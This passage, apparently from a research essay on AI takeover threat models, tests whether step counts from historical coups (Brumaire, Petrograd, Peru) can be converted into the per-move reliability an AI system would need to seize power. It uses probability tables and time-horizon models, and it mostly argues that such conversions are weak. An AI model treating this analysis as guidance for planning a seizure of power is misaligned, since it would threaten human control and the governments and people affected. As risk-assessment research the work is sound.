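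Without such checks, even 99.9% reliability per move would leave about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of success. The result shows that a very long sequence can be feasible if each move is easy and the system can correct mistakes before they take effect. It does not show that the models could have devised the plan, since the researchers supplied the procedure and divided up the work.

The number of moves in a historical seizure of power measures how many opportunities there were for something to go wrong. To judge how hard the plan was, we would also need to know how difficult each move was to find, how often it would fail, and whether the party could notice and repair the failure. A long list of moves could come from a party following a familiar routine, such as the Spanish practice of taking noble prisoners for ransom, while a short list could include one move that hardly anybody would have thought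 of.

### Which conversions are defensible?

The safest use of a count is to calculate how reliable a plan's moves would need to be, because this assumes nothing about how reliable an AI system is. If a plan has n moves, all of them are necessary and none can be retried, then an even chance of success requires an average reliability of 0.5^(1/n) per move (a geometric average, which allows for differences between moves). The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest counts for the three seizures.

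| Case | Range of counts | Chance of success at 90% per move | Reliability per move needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumaire | 3 to 27 | 73% to 6% | 79% to 97.5% |
| Petrograd | 2 to 10 | 81% to 35% | 71% to 93% |
| Peru | 2 to 72 | 81% to 0.05% | 71% to 99% |

The third column assigns the same reliability to a whole military campaign and a single message, which is the mistake about grain. The last column avoids it because dividing a plan more finely raises the reliability required of each part. But it doesn't show whether 79% on a large move is harder to achieve than 97.5% on a small one. That would require testing a system on moves of those sizes.

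Even the last column overstates the requirement if the party could have recovered from a failure, as Bonaparte did. The lower counts include only decisive moves, so they leave out any risk from the other moves.

A second conversion, from leadership decisions to plan length, is defensible if there is evidence of what the leaders had planned. For Brumaire, we could use the three steps in Sieyès's plan as the lower end and the 15 decisions in the wide window as the upper end. We could then reasonably say that a planner who wanted to repeat the coup in the same circumstances would have to work out roughly 3 to 15 steps, each about the size of a leadership decision. At 90% reliability per step, the chance of success would be 73% with 3 steps and 21% with 15. An even chance would require 79% reliability per step with 3 steps and 95.5% with 15. The upper end probably includes some improvisation,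 while the lower end leaves out details that somebody had to settle. This range is much narrower than 3 to 27, but at 90% reliability it is still too wide to show whether the plan would be more likely to succeed or fail.

The range would apply to an AI system only if it started with resources like those of Sieyès, who was already one of the five Directors and had a famous general on his side. A system without such resources would need more steps to get them, and we can't tell from the count how many.

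Converting moves into hours of human work to use METR's horizons is much harder to defend. If we guess that each move in Brumaire took one to eight hours of skilled work, the count of 3 to 27 moves becomes 3 to 216 hours. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the constant-hazard model gives a chance of success from 88% down to about 0.01%, and the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 78% down to 4%. These ranges are too wide to be useful. The calculation also ignores that hundreds of soldiers were working at once, and it uses a horizon from tasks in which nobody was trying to stop the system.

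It is also a mistake to combine a historical count with a reliability from the 32-step simulation or the Tower of Hanoi. Their designers divided the work into steps by their own rules, so the coder effects don't cancel, and between a historical move and a test step, one may be a hundred times larger than the other.

A better approach would be to use one codebook for historical seizures of power and for long, harmless tasks that AI systems have attempted, such as running a simulated business or playing Civilization V. The same coders could count the leadership decisions in each. Researchers could then see how often systems completed tasks with 10 or 30 decisions, and the success rates would at least refer to the same kind of move as the historical counts. Even so, the historical counts might reflect improvisation rather than a plan, and opponents in a game would be a poor guide to how real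 governments respond.
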